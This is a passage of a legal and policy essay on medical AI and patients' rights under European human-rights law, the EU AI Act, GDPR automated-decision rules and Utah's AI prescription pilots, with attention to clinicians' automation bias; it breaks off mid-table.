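The Covenant sets the most ambitious goal. Prince, Ong and colleagues explain in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) that the UN committee divides this goal into four requirements. Care must be available in sufficient quantity. It must be accessible to everyone without discrimination, including people who live far from a hospital or have little money. It must be acceptable, meaning ethical and culturally appropriate, and it must be of good quality, which includes using medically appropriate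 devices. A navigation system that only a few city hospitals own may be a problem of accessibility, while one that shows an instrument three millimetres from its true position is a problem of quality.

The committee's interpretations carry considerable weight but are not legally binding. The Covenant requires states to move towards the best possible care as quickly and effectively as their resources allow, rather than provide it at once. Lawyers call this progressive realisation. Even the poorest states must not discriminate in health care and must have a national plan for meeting the right to health.

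The European Convention is often the most useful of the four treaties to an injured patient, although it does not guarantee a right to health as such. She can bring her own case to the European Court once she has tried the national courts, and the Court's judgments bind the state. Under the Social Charter, only organisations can bring complaints, and only against states that have accepted the procedure.

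### When a doctor's error becomes the state's responsibility

The leading judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), concerns António Fernandes, who had nasal polyps removed in November 1997 and went home the next day. That night he returned to hospital with violent headaches. The doctors on duty thought his problem was psychological and prescribed tranquilisers, but the next team found bacterial meningitis. Over the following three months he developed ulcers and a bowel infection, and he died in March 1998 of septicaemia after a perforation in his digestive tract.

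His widow argued that a hospital infection and a series of medical errors had killed him. In 2015 a seven-judge chamber found that poor coordination between two hospital departments had deprived him of proper emergency care, and that Portugal had therefore failed to protect his life. The Grand Chamber reversed that finding by fifteen votes to two.

The Grand Chamber's main rule is that a state does not breach Article 2 merely because a health professional makes an error of judgement or staff coordinate badly, provided the state has made adequate provision for high professional standards and for protecting patients' lives. The reason is partly practical, since two judges who dissented from the 2015 decision had warned that it would turn the Court into "a first- and last-instance medical malpractice court" (Strasbourg Observers, *Medical negligence after Lopes de Sousa Fernandes*, 2018). The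 Grand Chamber also said that it should not normally second-guess doctors' clinical decisions or the findings of national medical experts.

The state must, however, have effective rules that compel public and private hospitals to take appropriate measures to protect patients' lives. It must also supervise hospitals and enforce the rules. But a patient or her family must show that a gap in the rules, or in their enforcement, worked to her detriment, because the Court does not assess a country's regulations in the abstract.

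Patients can win claims that a state failed in its duty to regulate. *Medical negligence* (2024), a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, describes a 2018 case against Georgia in which the Court found such a failure. A young man had died in a hospital that was carrying out medical procedures without a licence, and some of the doctors treating him lacked the required licences or qualifications.

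The Grand Chamber also described two exceptional situations in which a state can be responsible for what health-care providers do. In one, staff knowingly endanger a patient's life by denying access to life-saving emergency treatment. In the other, a systemic failure in hospital services deprives a patient of such treatment, and the authorities knew or should have known of the risk but did not act. An earlier case against Turkey involved the second situation, after a premature baby died in a region where the shortage of suitable hospital care was chronic and widely known.

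A case falls into this exceptional category only if it meets four conditions. Staff must have refused emergency treatment while fully aware of the danger, the failure must be genuinely systemic, it must be linked to the patient's harm, and it must result from the state's failure to regulate. Strasbourg Observers points out that this makes little sense. A failure to regulate that harms a patient is already enough in an ordinary negligence case, so a patient who was denied emergency care seems to have to prove more than one who received bad care. The test also applies the same conditions to knowing refusals of care and to systemic failures, although a hospital can be too full to admit a patient without any doctor knowingly abandoning her. The criticism looks right on the text of the judgment, and treating the conditions as alternatives, as the article suggests, would make more sense.

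### The duty to investigate

Portugal still lost the case, because the judges unanimously found its investigation inadequate. The health inspectorate took two years to open an investigation and another year to appoint someone to lead it. The widow's claim for compensation lasted almost ten years. The national courts had also treated her husband's illnesses as separate incidents, without properly examining whether an infection from the first operation had led to the others. The Court awarded the widow €23,000 for distress and frustration.

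A state must have an independent legal system that can establish why a patient died and hold those responsible to account. The medical experts must be independent of the people whose conduct they assess, and the proceedings must be thorough and reasonably quick. In cases of unintentional harm, the duty may arise only once the family starts proceedings, and a civil claim can be enough without a prosecution. The family has no right to a particular result, so a careful inquiry that finds no negligence can satisfy Article 2.

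The European Court of Human Rights guide lists 25 Article 2 cases on medical negligence. By a count of its entries, the Court found only a procedural violation, meaning a failure to investigate or provide redress, in 14 of them. The guide records a breach of the duty to protect life in two, and in one other it doesn't specify which part of Article 2 the state violated. The list is a selection, so these proportions are rough, but a patient has a better chance of proving that the state's investigation was inadequate than that its regulation was.

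Strasbourg Observers raises the concern that this emphasis on procedure leaves states free to neglect the substance of the right. A thorough inquiry into each death does little for the next patient if nobody changes the rule that contributed to it. But a state can hardly know which rule to change without finding out what went wrong.

### A patient injured by a wrong display

If the patient in the sinus operation described at the start survived with a lasting injury, her case would fall under Article 8. The Court has carried over almost identical duties to that article from Article 2.

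The surgeon's mistake alone would not make the state responsible, and that should not change because automation bias caused it. The exceptional category would not help the patient either, because it excludes people who received "deficient, incorrect or delayed treatment", and she received treatment that went wrong. The exclusion would apparently apply even if the same fault affected every hospital in the country. She would have to show that the state's rules or their enforcement were inadequate, or that the state failed to investigate.

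The patient in the sinus case would find it hard to base a claim on device approval. The Court applies the duty to protect life to any activity, public or private, that may endanger it, so states very probably must regulate surgical software. The European Union already does. Its device regulation covers any AI system with a medical purpose and sorts devices into classes by risk, as the Council of Europe's *Report on the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare and its impact* (2024) explains. It is unclear how strict the approval must be. In the patient's case, the system worked as designed until someone knocked the marker. She could argue that regulators should have required an alarm for a displaced marker, but the Court generally leaves the choice of means to the state, so such a specific demand would probably fail. She would have a better argument if the software itself had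 been faulty, as with the TruDi curettes, and the regulator had known and done nothing.

Her case on hospital standards would be stronger. Under settled law, the state must compel hospitals to take appropriate protective measures and must supervise them. None of the judgments discussed here prescribes a specific surgical check, so it is an inference that these measures include a landmark test before each critical step, although the German survey of surgeons supports making such tests compulsory. If the hospital already required the test and the surgeon skipped it, the Court would probably treat this as an individual error. If inspectors knew that surgeons routinely skipped it and did nothing, the problem would be enforcement, which is the state's responsibility.

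The law on training is settled only in general terms. States must secure high professional standards, and the Georgian case shows that letting unqualified people treat patients can breach that duty. According to the official commentary on Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention, the current state of the art determines the skill expected of a health professional. One can infer that surgeons who use navigation should know how it fails and still be able to recognise the landmarks they need to test it. Qazi's first trial suggests that a course on AI would be weak protection by itself, but a court might accept one as a reasonable measure because states have a wide choice of means.

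For incident reporting, the nearest authority is something the European Court of Human Rights said about prompt proceedings. Hospitals and staff need to know about errors in order to correct deficiencies and prevent similar ones. It is a short step from there to a duty to collect reports of software faults, but the Court has not clearly taken it. The step makes particular sense for software, because the same fault can injure patients in many hospitals before anyone connects the cases. A useful system would also record how often surgeons use each device, the figure missing from the TruDi reports. (The patients in the Texas lawsuits could not rely on these treaties in any case. The United States is outside the Council of Europe and has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.)

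The patient's strongest claim would be to an investigation. Once she starts proceedings, the state must provide an independent, thorough and reasonably quick way to find out what happened. The Court criticised Portugal for examining linked events in isolation. We can safely infer that an inquiry would probably be inadequate if it examined where the surgeon put the instrument but not what the screen showed. A state that lets hospitals use systems that keep no record of the display may therefore be unable to meet its settled duty to investigate. If only the manufacturer's engineers can read the records, the state will struggle to show that its experts are independent.

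### What the Council of Europe has said about AI and doctors

Several Council of Europe documents deal directly with AI in medicine. None binds states, but they show how the organisation's politicians and experts think the treaties should apply.

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Sayek Böke (2020) asked states to have independent institutions evaluate medical AI before its use and to clarify who is liable for harm. She also wanted a guarantee that trained health professionals would always validate decisions made with AI. Such validation protects patients only if the professional really checks the output.

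Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher, took up that problem in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the doctor-patient relationship*, a report for the organisation. Its chapter *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* groups together automation bias, de-skilling and displaced liability. Clinicians may trust a system because it seems objective, accurate or complex, rather than because anyone has shown that it works. Relying on it can stop them developing their own skills and the shared norms of good practice that doctors learn by treating patients. Responsibilities once held by doctors pass to companies outside the medical profession, and it may be unclear who answers for a failure.

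Mittelstadt argues that human expertise protects patients from errors made by other people and by machines. His main conclusion is that if automation bias or de-skilling weakens this protection, something else has to replace it. He proposes rigorous testing and proof of clinical benefit before hospitals use a system.

This is a good argument for testing, but testing before use can replace only part of what the surgeon did. No laboratory test would have revealed that someone in this operating theatre would knock the marker. The surgeon was the only person who could notice, and if she no longer can, the hospital needs another check during the operation. Testing should also include the clinicians who will use the system, because a machine that is usually accurate can still lead them into errors when it fails.

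Mittelstadt also suggests that a reduction in clinical oversight could potentially violate Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention. Article 4 requires care to meet professional standards, and it is unclear whether those standards bind the makers of AI systems. A chatbot that treats patients directly might therefore provide care that no professional standard governs. The suggestion is plausible for such a chatbot but harder to apply to surgical navigation, where the surgeon remains present and fully bound by her profession's standards, however much she defers to the system.

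The Council of Europe's biomedicine committee divides responsibility more explicitly in its 2024 report. Developers must design systems responsibly, and health professionals and providers must use them as intended and within ethical and legal guidelines. The committee wants continuous training, clear rules on who is responsible for what, and certification of high-risk systems. It accepts that doctors will lose some skills as they gain others, but says this should not happen too fast because heavy dependence on one technology may make a practice more vulnerable.

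The committee also wants doctors to be free to oppose an AI output when there is enough uncertainty about it. That would help a doctor who has doubts but fears criticism for acting on them, though not the surgeon in the sinus case, whose doubts disappeared when she looked back at the screen. Another of the committee's ideas is to protect professionals from liability for bad outcomes if they follow their training and the relevant instructions. This would encourage surgeons to check the display if the instructions require a landmark test, but to defer to it if the instructions are merely to follow it.

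The 2026 handbook is less specific. Its chapter on health care lists robotic surgery among the main uses of AI and "de-skilling" among the concerns, but it doesn't discuss automation bias or give a rule on how surgeons should check their screens. The handbook also states that it does not predict how courts will decide future cases.

### The Framework Convention on AI

In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It binds only the states that ratify it. Lebret argues in *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that for health the treaty is mainly a procedural step. It gives patients new safeguards, but it does not adapt their existing rights to digital medicine or take an approach that spans different human rights.

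The treaty's text largely supports this view. States must ensure that people can get information about AI systems that may significantly affect their human rights, that this information is sufficient for them to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. States must also have a process for assessing and reducing risks. The treaty does not specify how accurate a medical system must be or when a clinician must check it. Health appears in the preamble, which in the Council of Europe's final draft only encourages states to consider wider risks, including risks to human health.

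Procedural protections can help injured patients, so "mainly procedural" is a milder criticism of the treaty than it sounds. Patients who win in Strasbourg usually do so because of a bad investigation, and information is what an injured patient most often lacks. A duty to document how a system works and let her see the relevant parts could decide whether her claim succeeds. The treaty also had less need to restate the right to health, since the Convention and the Social Charter apply to AI anyway, including in states that never ratify the new treaty. Lebret's criticism is more persuasive about prevention. The right to complain about a faulty display does not help the surgeon during the operation, and it helps the next patient only if somebody acts on the complaint.

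Private hospitals and companies are another weak point. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the treaty covers the use of AI by both public authorities and private actors. States must apply its obligations to public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, but may choose other measures for the risks private actors create. A patient's protection under the treaty could therefore depend on who owns the hospital. The Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved the draft in April 2024 but regretted this imbalance, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour of AI and Human Rights Convention*. The European Court's case law is better on this point because the duty to regulate covers both public and private hospitals.

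### Whether patients have a claim to AI-supported care

Prince and colleagues argue that the right to health can require the use of AI as well as limit it. The Covenant promises the highest attainable standard of health, and that standard rises as technology improves. Vaccines, for example, were once new, and the right now includes access to them. If AI makes care much better or more efficient, or provides a treatment that nothing else can, states should not restrict it unnecessarily and may have to invest in it.

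The claim is limited to a standard of care and doesn't cover any particular product, just as a right to internet access would not be a right to a particular search engine. It depends on evidence, cost and the state's resources, and it doesn't put AI ahead of food or clean water. The Oviedo Convention gives it some support, because the official commentary on Article 3 calls for care "of a fitting standard in the light of scientific progress".

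The argument for using AI is most persuasive where specialists are scarce. Prince and colleagues describe an AI model from Singapore that grades narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans. In a city hospital it mainly saves radiologists' time, but in a region with few or no radiologists, it could identify patients who need referral and would otherwise wait or go undiagnosed. Over-reliance does harm when a wrong output displaces a correct human judgement, and where no specialist would have read the scan, there may be no such judgement to displace. However, the 2024 Council of Europe report warns of a two-tier system in which wealthier patients see doctors and poorer ones get chatbots. Both outcomes are possible, since a tool that fills a gap in care may later give a health ministry an excuse not to hire staff.

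The comparison with vaccines is weaker for decision support because a vaccine works regardless of the nurse's opinion of it, while the benefit of an AI diagnosis depends on what the doctor does with it. Much of the evidence that Prince and colleagues cite concerns the accuracy of an AI by itself or the money it might save. But in Agarwal's study, an accurate AI did not make radiologists more accurate on average. A claim to AI-supported care therefore needs evidence that patients do better when clinicians use the system, and a high score on a set of test images is not enough. The Swedish mammography trial comes close to providing that evidence for breast screening.

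Even with good evidence, an individual patient would struggle to enforce the claim. In the Portuguese case, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that states must decide how to divide limited health budgets. It also cited an earlier case in which it had refused to require any particular system of access to unauthorised medicines for terminally ill patients. The claim is stronger under the Covenant and the Social Charter, as a standard for judging national policy over time. For example, a government that banned a proven screening tool because it sometimes misleads radiologists would have to explain why it accepted the cancers missed as a result.

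Patients' claim to AI is compatible with their claim to protection from its errors. Removing navigation would endanger some patients, just as a wrong display endangers others. The right to health supports keeping navigation and requiring surgeons to test it.

### When the machine is wrong more often for some patients

A system can improve care on average and still make it worse for one group. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, models trained mostly on data from some populations may misdiagnose people from other populations or underestimate how ill they are. It names women and girls, ethnic minorities, indigenous populations, older people and people with disabilities. Its examples include misdiagnosed skin conditions and a system for prioritising kidney transplants whose biased historical data put some patients at a disadvantage.

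Automation bias adds to the problem, as the clinician in the earlier example shows. She is right 80% of the time when she works alone, 92% when the AI is right and 45% when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right for 92% of patients in a majority group but only 70% of those in a minority group.

| Group | Patients | AI right | Errors without the AI | Errors with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 92% | 180 | 106 |
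| Minority | 100 | 70% | 20 | 22 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 90% | 200 | 128 |

Errors across the hospital fall from 200 to 128, but patients in the minority do slightly worse than before. They would do better if the clinician relied on the AI less in their cases, but she may not know that it is less accurate for them, and its good record with most of her patients gives her a reason to trust it with all of them.

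The duty not to discriminate in health care applies immediately, so a state cannot plead progressive realisation here. Article 14 of the European Convention and a similar clause in the revised Social Charter also prohibit discrimination in the rights those treaties protect. But unequal error rates do not automatically break these rules. The official commentary on the Oviedo Convention defines equitable access as above all the absence of unjustified discrimination, which is not the same as absolute equality. If the AI were right for 80% of the minority, their errors would fall from 20 to about 17. They would gain less than the majority, but withdrawing the system from everyone would harm them too. Using a system on a group whose care it makes worse is much harder to justify, especially when the hospital could have clinicians assess those patients without it.

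No judgment discussed here has applied these rules to a medical AI system, so it is uncertain where a court would draw the line, but the first steps for states and hospitals are clearer. Mittelstadt argues that they need to test the trained system's outputs for each group, because representative training data can reproduce existing inequalities. For decision support, they should also test clinicians' decisions with and without the system, since two groups with the same rate of wrong outputs may still suffer different amounts of harm. These tests require records of which patients belong to which group, which hospitals often lack. Data protection rules can make such records difficult to collect or use, so rules meant to protect patients' privacy may also make it harder to detect that a system is failing them.

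## Consent, explanation and decisions made without a clinician

Testing a system on each group of patients protects them collectively. Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention also protects each patient individually, by prohibiting treatment without her free and informed consent. Before any intervention, she must receive appropriate information about its purpose, nature, consequences and risks, and she can withdraw her consent at any time. The official commentary, which the Council of Europe quotes in its 2024 report, adds that the information must be objective and clear and cover any risks arising from her own characteristics. If she asks for more information, she must get an adequate answer.

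Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights leads to much the same duty. Treating a competent adult without her consent interferes with the physical integrity that Article 8 protects. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states need rules to ensure that doctors tell patients about the foreseeable effects of a planned procedure.

### What a patient needs to know about the software

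Neither article mentions software, so we have to infer what a patient should be told about it. A robot that cuts on its own is part of the nature of the operation, and a malfunction is one of the risks, so the surgeon should explain both. Software that only suggested the operation is a harder case, because the operation would be the same if a colleague had suggested it. But the patient agrees to lose tissue because someone thinks it is diseased, and her confidence in that diagnosis should depend partly on where it came from.

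Sometimes the clinician cannot explain the output. Van Kolfschooten (2024) argues in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* that patients need to understand the implications of a medical decision to consent to it, and that trust may suffer if neither doctor nor patient can explain how an AI reached a diagnosis. Yet patients validly consent to general anaesthetics every day, although doctors still can't fully explain how they cause unconsciousness. Article 5 requires information about the purpose, consequences and risks of an intervention, which a doctor can often give without knowing how the software works. She can tell the patient how often the software is right for similar patients, whether anything else supports its result, and what would happen if they waited for another test.

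A clinician can explain a recommendation based partly on software when she also has evidence of her own. If software marks a spot on a mammogram and the radiologist also finds it suspicious, she can explain why she wants a biopsy. But if the software predicts cancer from a pattern no radiologist can see, and a surgeon proposes removing the breast, the surgeon can report the software's average accuracy but cannot tell whether it has misjudged this patient. The patient could still give informed consent if the surgeon told her this, but not if the surgeon presented the prediction as the surgeon's own finding.

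Automation bias makes it difficult for a surgeon to be honest with a patient about how much she relied on software. If she deferred to it without noticing, she sincerely believes that she agrees with it and will tell the patient so. The patient may then think that the surgeon and the software reached their opinions independently, when there is only one opinion. A record of what the surgeon thought before she saw the output would help both her and the patient.

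### Whether to tell every patient

The Council of Europe wants patients to know when they are interacting with an AI system and to receive a clear explanation in cases that matter to them. Disclosure respects the patient's choice and can also catch errors. A patient who learns that software chose her dose from her records may mention that she stopped taking one of the listed drugs. If she doesn't know that software was involved, she has no reason to ask for a second opinion that doesn't rely on it.

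Routine disclosure also has drawbacks. Hospitals use AI for tasks such as sharpening scans and reducing radiation doses, and a list of every program would make the one that mattered hard to find. Van Kolfschooten notes, in the context of data protection, that people often click to consent without reading the conditions. A form might also protect the hospital more than the patient if the hospital later treats her signature as acceptance of the software's mistakes. And some patients might turn down a more accurate service because the word "AI" alarmed them.

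A general notice seems enough for software that runs in the background. A patient should have a proper conversation about the software if it will act on her body, if its output is the main reason for the recommendation, if her doctor disagrees with that output, or if the software works less well for people like her. Each of these facts could reasonably change her decision.

Telling a patient about AI is easier than letting her refuse it. The Council of Europe says patients need to be able to accept or refuse AI in their care, and to seek a second opinion without it "where possible". The draft did not include "where possible". European doctors' associations asked for the phrase in CPME's *Report on the impact of AI on the ‘patient-doctor’ relationship* (2024), because a professional cannot always separate the AI from the rest of a system. Deskilling could make refusal harder still. If a clinician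 can no longer do the work without AI, a patient who refuses it may have to find another clinician or go without care.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, with exceptions. Such a decision is lawful if the person explicitly consents, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if a contract makes it necessary. A decision that uses health data requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, so a contract is not enough. A person who has consented can still ask for human intervention,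 give her point of view and contest the decision.

In a hospital, a doctor usually approves the machine's output, so the decision does not look solely automated. The SCHUFA judgment casts doubt on whether that approval is always enough. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned down a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

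The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally lacked the information to do so.

Suppose a company's software scores patients referred to an overbooked specialist clinic, and a doctor signs every rejection. Of 300 patients with low scores, she rejects 290. Under the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself looks like a decision, even though she signed the rejections. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the credit score. In a medical case, records of how often doctors overruled the software could matter as much.

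However, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the doctor defers to the software. If she would have rejected 280 of those patients without seeing their scores, the software makes little difference, but if she would have rejected only 150, about 140 patients lose their appointments because of it. In the Spanish simulation, physicians often agreed with suggestions they could not see, so a court should ask, where possible, for a comparison with the decisions doctors make without the scores. Research on automation bias could then help to show whether the doctor made the decision herself or merely approved the software's.

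Applying SCHUFA to medicine is an inference, since the ruling concerns credit agencies and the lenders who use their scores. The gap in protection is also smaller if a hospital runs its own software, because the patient can ask the hospital for an explanation. Many outputs would probably fall outside Article 22. For example, a box around a possible polyp does not significantly affect a patient if the doctor examines the polyp and makes her own decision.

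If Article 22 does apply, a hospital that let software decide an unconscious patient's emergency treatment would need a law authorising it, because the patient could not give explicit consent. Even when a patient uses the right to human intervention, a second doctor who starts from the same output may defer to it just as the first one did.

### The explanation most patients cannot claim

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

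The right to an explanation would suit many injured patients, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Most AI medical devices that count as high-risk do so because EU product safety law already regulates them, not because Annex III lists them. Annex III does include systems for emergency patient triage and some that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. A patient whom triage software puts at the back of the queue may therefore be entitled to an explanation, but a patient who loses healthy tissue because diagnostic software misclassified it as cancerous is not.

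Even a listed system may fall outside Article 86. AlgoSoc warns that operators could claim one of the Act's exceptions, for instance by arguing that their system only performs a preparatory task. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Consent law does not make up for this omission. A patient can ask her doctor for more information before treatment, and the doctor must answer adequately. But the doctor may not know why the software produced its result, and a patient often needs the explanation only after something has gone wrong. There is no obvious reason to give her a weaker claim to an explanation because the software is a medical device.

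### Prescriptions without a prescriber

In most of the cases so far, a clinician at least approved the output. Utah has begun to let software issue prescriptions that no clinician has approved individually. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time to test whether the state should change them.

Its first medical pilot, announced in January 2026, lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed the previous October. A patient verifies her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks a prescription database. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in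 her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries and excluded controlled substances.

New prescriptions followed on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health began treating acne in adults. The company's app scans the patient's face, grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot excludes severe acne and some patients at higher risk, such as pregnant women, and the company must report any adverse event within 24 hours.

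Both agreements reduce physicians' involvement in stages.

| Physician review | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After it goes out, in every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| After it goes out, in a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample of later prescriptions |

Reports differ on Nolla's last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly samples, while HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10%.

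In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot immediately, but it did not address the board's concern about the later stages.

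The state later tightened the terms. Doctronic can now move to the second stage for only one group of medicines at a time, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Nolla met the licensing board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

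### Responsibility and appeal as review thins

Under Utah's agreements, every prescription still carries a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients that this makes a practitioner accountable for each order and that licensing standards for these professionals have not changed. However, in the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a physician for relying on the AI if her only role in a renewal was as the named prescriber and she had no direct contact with the patient.

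It would be unfair to punish a doctor for a prescription she never saw. But if she never saw it, patients can learn little from her name about who made the decision. Patients keep their ordinary legal remedies, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. This shifts responsibility towards the company, which seems right, though patients who read only the label may not realise it.

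Doctronic must also tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and patients can ask for a human physician at any point. These rights work best when the software wrongly refuses a renewal, because the patient knows at once that she did not get her medicine. If it wrongly approves one, she gets what she asked for and has no reason to object until she becomes ill.

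Reviewing a sample of prescriptions cannot protect the patient who receives a dangerous one, because the review happens after the prescription has gone out. Sampling can help the state detect common faults but is a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. The reviewing physician would still have to recognise the error.

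The early stages also give limited reassurance about rare harms. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients receives a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding. Even after 250 renewals without a harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

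Automation bias among the reviewing physicians could make Doctronic's results look better than they are. The company must report how often physicians agree with its software, and good results help it move to the next stage. If physicians start from the software's decision and defer to it, agreement will rise, and the state may reduce review based on inflated results. The test would be fairer if physicians decided some requests before seeing the software's answer.

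### Removing a check that does little

A nominal human check can mislead patients. They may believe that a doctor considered their case when the doctor spent two seconds approving the machine's output. If the output is wrong, the doctor may take the blame for an error she had no realistic chance of catching. The approval may also make it harder for patients to show that Article 22 applies. Prescription renewals already have some of these problems because, as Doctronic points out in its proposal, clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. Doctronic's software at least asks about side effects at each renewal.

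Whether patients would be safer without the clinician's check is a separate question. In the earlier example, the clinician catches 45 of the AI's 100 errors in 1,000 patients but introduces 72 of her own, so following the AI every time would produce 100 errors instead of 127. If she caught and introduced errors at the same rates, her check would reduce total errors only if the AI were right less than about 85% of the time. At the example's 90%, her check would still be worth keeping if the errors she caught were much more dangerous than the ones she introduced.

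A hospital or regulator could measure how well a check works by planting known errors in a safe test and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, removing the check is more honest than advertising it, provided that the patient knows and the company is accountable for the result. Removing it should also free money and staff for better safeguards. Utah has gone partway by telling patients and pharmacists that AI is involved, but it keeps a physician's name on prescriptions that may not have been read by any physician.

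### What patients say about semi-autonomous surgery

Patients might accept less human involvement in a prescription than in an operation. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 recent surgical patients at one US medical centre about robots that could perform some actions or make some decisions without the surgeon's direct control.

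Overall, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have such an operation. Just under half were highly willing if the robot controlled the instruments (the paper gives both 43% and 46%), but only 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present. Some worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over if a robot failed.

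Almost all participants (98%) said they would need to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% wanted to know the risk of unexpected complications, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. Participants compared disclosing the robot's role to disclosing that a trainee would take part in the operation. This comparison is a useful guide for consent, because a patient told about a trainee needs to know what the trainee will do and who will supervise, but has little use for a full account of how the trainee learned.

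These were hypothetical choices by a small group. The researchers contacted 572 patients to recruit 50, and the interviewers described several benefits of the robots before asking for opinions. They also avoided the term "AI", which might have changed some answers. The percentages are therefore rough, but the large difference between controlling instruments and making disabling decisions is probably real.

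### A right to a human decision

Van Kolfschooten proposes an EU charter with a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making and a right to meaningful human contact. One argument for these rights is that a person can notice something the software's questions did not cover. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires judgement, context and accountability. Some decisions also depend on what the patient values. Software may estimate the chance that an operation will relieve pain or cause paralysis, but it cannot determine how much risk of paralysis a particular patient should accept to be free of pain.

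That last argument supports the patient's right to decide more than the doctor's. Although a good doctor helps her work out what she wants, a hurried one may impose his own preferences. The argument is also weak for a routine renewal that the patient has asked for.

The case against a strict right rests on access and accuracy. Nolla says that people in Utah wait an average of 61 days for a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none, according to KDXU. Its app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist's visit typically costs $150 to $300. Requiring a human decision every time would give some patients a better decision but leave others without one. Where software is clearly more accurate than the available clinicians, the requirement would also lead to avoidable errors.

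A right to a human decision that the patient can waive is therefore better than a ban on automated decisions. She could accept the software's decision or ask for a person, much as Article 22 allows with explicit consent. The default should depend on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. An adult with mild acne can stop using a cream that irritates her skin. A surgical patient under anaesthetic cannot object to a robot's decision, so a surgeon should be there and able to take over. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies a similar rule, demanding more evidence as the possible harm grows, though including blood thinners in its first pilot fits that rule only loosely.

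The option to ask for a person is worth little if the patient must wait two months or the doctor merely repeats the software's recommendation. The health system would have to pay for enough clinicians who can examine the patient afresh and have the authority to overrule the software. These clinicians would also need regular practice at making such decisions without it.

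## Oversight rules and liability when a clinician follows the machine

A clinician with the authority to overrule a machine may still defer to it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand, check, override and stop it, and should be aware of this tendency to defer, which the Act calls automation bias. When oversight fails and a patient is injured, liability law determines who pays. Fear of a lawsuit may also affect whether doctors follow the machine.

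### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Makers may build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The system must enable the person overseeing it to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the earlier experiments suggest how much protection each would give.

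| What the person must be able to do | Example in surgery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | Know that a knocked marker shifts the display | Skitka's students knew their aid could fail and still followed it |
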